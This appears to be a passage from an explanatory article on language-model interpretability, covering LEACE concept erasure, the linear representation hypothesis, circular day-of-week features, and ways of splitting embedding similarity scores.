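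The average score is 0.2 both for patients with a tube (0.8 − 0.6) and for those without, so it doesn't distinguish the two groups. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a tube lowers the score by exactly 0.6, so anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can tell from the score whether they have a tube.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. If the diagnosis and the tube are associated, no method can equalize the averages both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping a linear signal for the diagnosis. In tests on 85 pairs of attributes in face photos, information remained readable within groups in all four image models. LEACE's guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit it. A logistic probe trained on that data must fail, so its failure is not evidence about new data.

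Despite these limits, LEACE is useful for studying what a model relies on. *LEACE* reports that erasing part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time hurt the model's word predictions most in layer 11, whereas linear probes read parts of speech best in earlier layers. Removing information therefore does not always do the most damage in the layer where it is easiest to read.

The effect of erasing information also depends on the method. Erasing parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that changes the vectors more. Removing the same number of random dimensions had no visible effect. The model therefore relies on linearly readable grammatical information, but the older method alone would have made it seem to rely on that information much more.

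### Are concepts directions?

Much of this work is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that this is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same. The distinction matters because a model's outputs don't determine the angles between its directions.

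A text-generating model's next-token probabilities depend only on the dot products between the context vector and the tokens' output vectors. An invertible matrix can therefore change the angles between output vectors without changing those products, as it can with the word and context vectors of static embeddings. For example, doubling the first coordinate of every output vector and halving that of every context vector preserves the products, but the perpendicular output directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6. Whether two concepts are "at right angles" therefore depends on the choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors to get a number.

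Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a specific choice, the causal inner product. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, it brings the directions used for probing and steering into a single geometry. These directions can otherwise differ, as in LEACE, which reads along Σ⁻¹δ and changes the vector along δ. The definition of a concept direction also includes the causal condition that moving along it should leave the probabilities for unrelated concepts unchanged, as restated in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026). By this standard, the direction that made Gemma describe winter as both more beautiful and more kind isn't a pure beauty direction, unless kindness counts as related to beauty.

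### Days of the week on a circle

Another objection is that some concepts need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the hypothesis into two claims: that every feature lies along a line, and that a model's vectors are sparse sums of features. They dispute only the claim about lines. Their main example is the days of the week, which lie in order around a circle in a two-dimensional plane inside several models. If Monday has the number 0, day n is near

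(cos(2πn/7), sin(2πn/7)).

Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 on the first axis, so only the second axis distinguishes them. Adding two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees, which takes Saturday to Monday and Monday to Wednesday, while no constant shift along a line could do both.

A feature with two coordinates may really be two separate one-dimensional features, as latitude and longitude could be. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible only if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Real features meet this definition only to a degree.

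To test whether models use the circle formed by their vectors for the days of the week, researchers asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the day's vector to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire vector. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of 49 correctly, where guessing would give about 7. A model can therefore have the circle without being able to do this arithmetic.

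Researchers still disagree about what the circle represents. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves the vector slightly toward Sunday and "very late" moves it toward Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found them small. Clock times moved a day's vector by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the vector about as far as clock times did.

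They also steered the model as it predicted the hour of an event. Moving a day halfway to its neighbor along the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. So the model doesn't seem to use the position on the circle to track the time of day. In ordinary web text, the days formed seven clusters after Gupta and colleagues removed the shift that each context applies to all seven.

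This evidence favors seven separate states over a continuous ring. It doesn't restore the claim that every feature is a line, because Engels and colleagues' definition doesn't require continuity. Days are also discrete by nature, and Gupta and colleagues leave colors and other continuous concepts for future work. A 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, which Gupta and colleagues cite, is a more direct challenge. It found that models can represent cyclic concepts as circles without using the circle for the computation. The circular arrangement is well established, but its role in the arithmetic is less certain than the early interventions suggested.

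### Splitting a similarity score

With an embedding model, the gap between reading and use is narrower in one respect, because we know exactly how the final score comes from the vectors. For two embeddings s and t, a direction d of length 1 contributes

(s · d)(t · d)

to their dot product. As with S³BERT's blocks, the contributions of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the whole score. The ambiguity about angles also disappears, since stretching the space would change the scores.

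If the parts of a decomposition aren't at right angles, they also interact. When s = Σ aᵢdᵢ + r and t = Σ bⱼdⱼ + r′, the dot product is

s · t = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ) + (terms with r or r′).

A feature of one text can then contribute to the score through a different feature of the other text, and omitting the residuals can leave much of the score unexplained.

Even an exact split of a dot product is not unique. Suppose T and S are perpendicular unit vectors, with T representing the topic of film and S representing sentiment. "This film is superb" has the embedding 2T + S, and "This film is dreadful" has 2T − S, so their dot product is 3. The table shows two ways to split it, one using T and S and the other using (T + S)/√2 and (T − S)/√2, which stand for praise and criticism of films.

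| Directions | First contribution | Second contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and sentiment | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Praise and criticism | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

One split suggests that the sentences are similar despite their opposite sentiments. In the other, no component lowers the similarity score. The score alone isn't enough to choose between the two splits, so the choice of directions needs separate evidence, such as tests on new texts.

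A feature's contribution to the cosine also doesn't equal the effect of removing that feature. Both embeddings in the example have length √5, so their cosine is 3/5, or 0.6, of which sentiment contributes −0.2. Removing sentiment from both vectors raises the cosine to 1, an increase of 0.4 rather than 0.2, because it also shortens the vectors.

One can split the score by tokens instead. If s and t are plain averages of n and m token vectors x and y, then

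s · t = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ · yⱼ.

Splitting the score by token pairs shows which pairs raise it, but not which words are responsible. In Pythia, commas carried much of a review's sentiment. If an embedding model does something similar, the split could assign the effect of "superb" to a comma. Testing whether "superb" matters requires replacing it and embedding the text again.

In search, explaining why one document ranks above another is often more useful than explaining a single score. For a query q, the scores of documents t and t′ differ by q · (t − t′). An offset shared by all embeddings can account for most of each score, but it cancels in this difference, leaving only what distinguishes the two documents.
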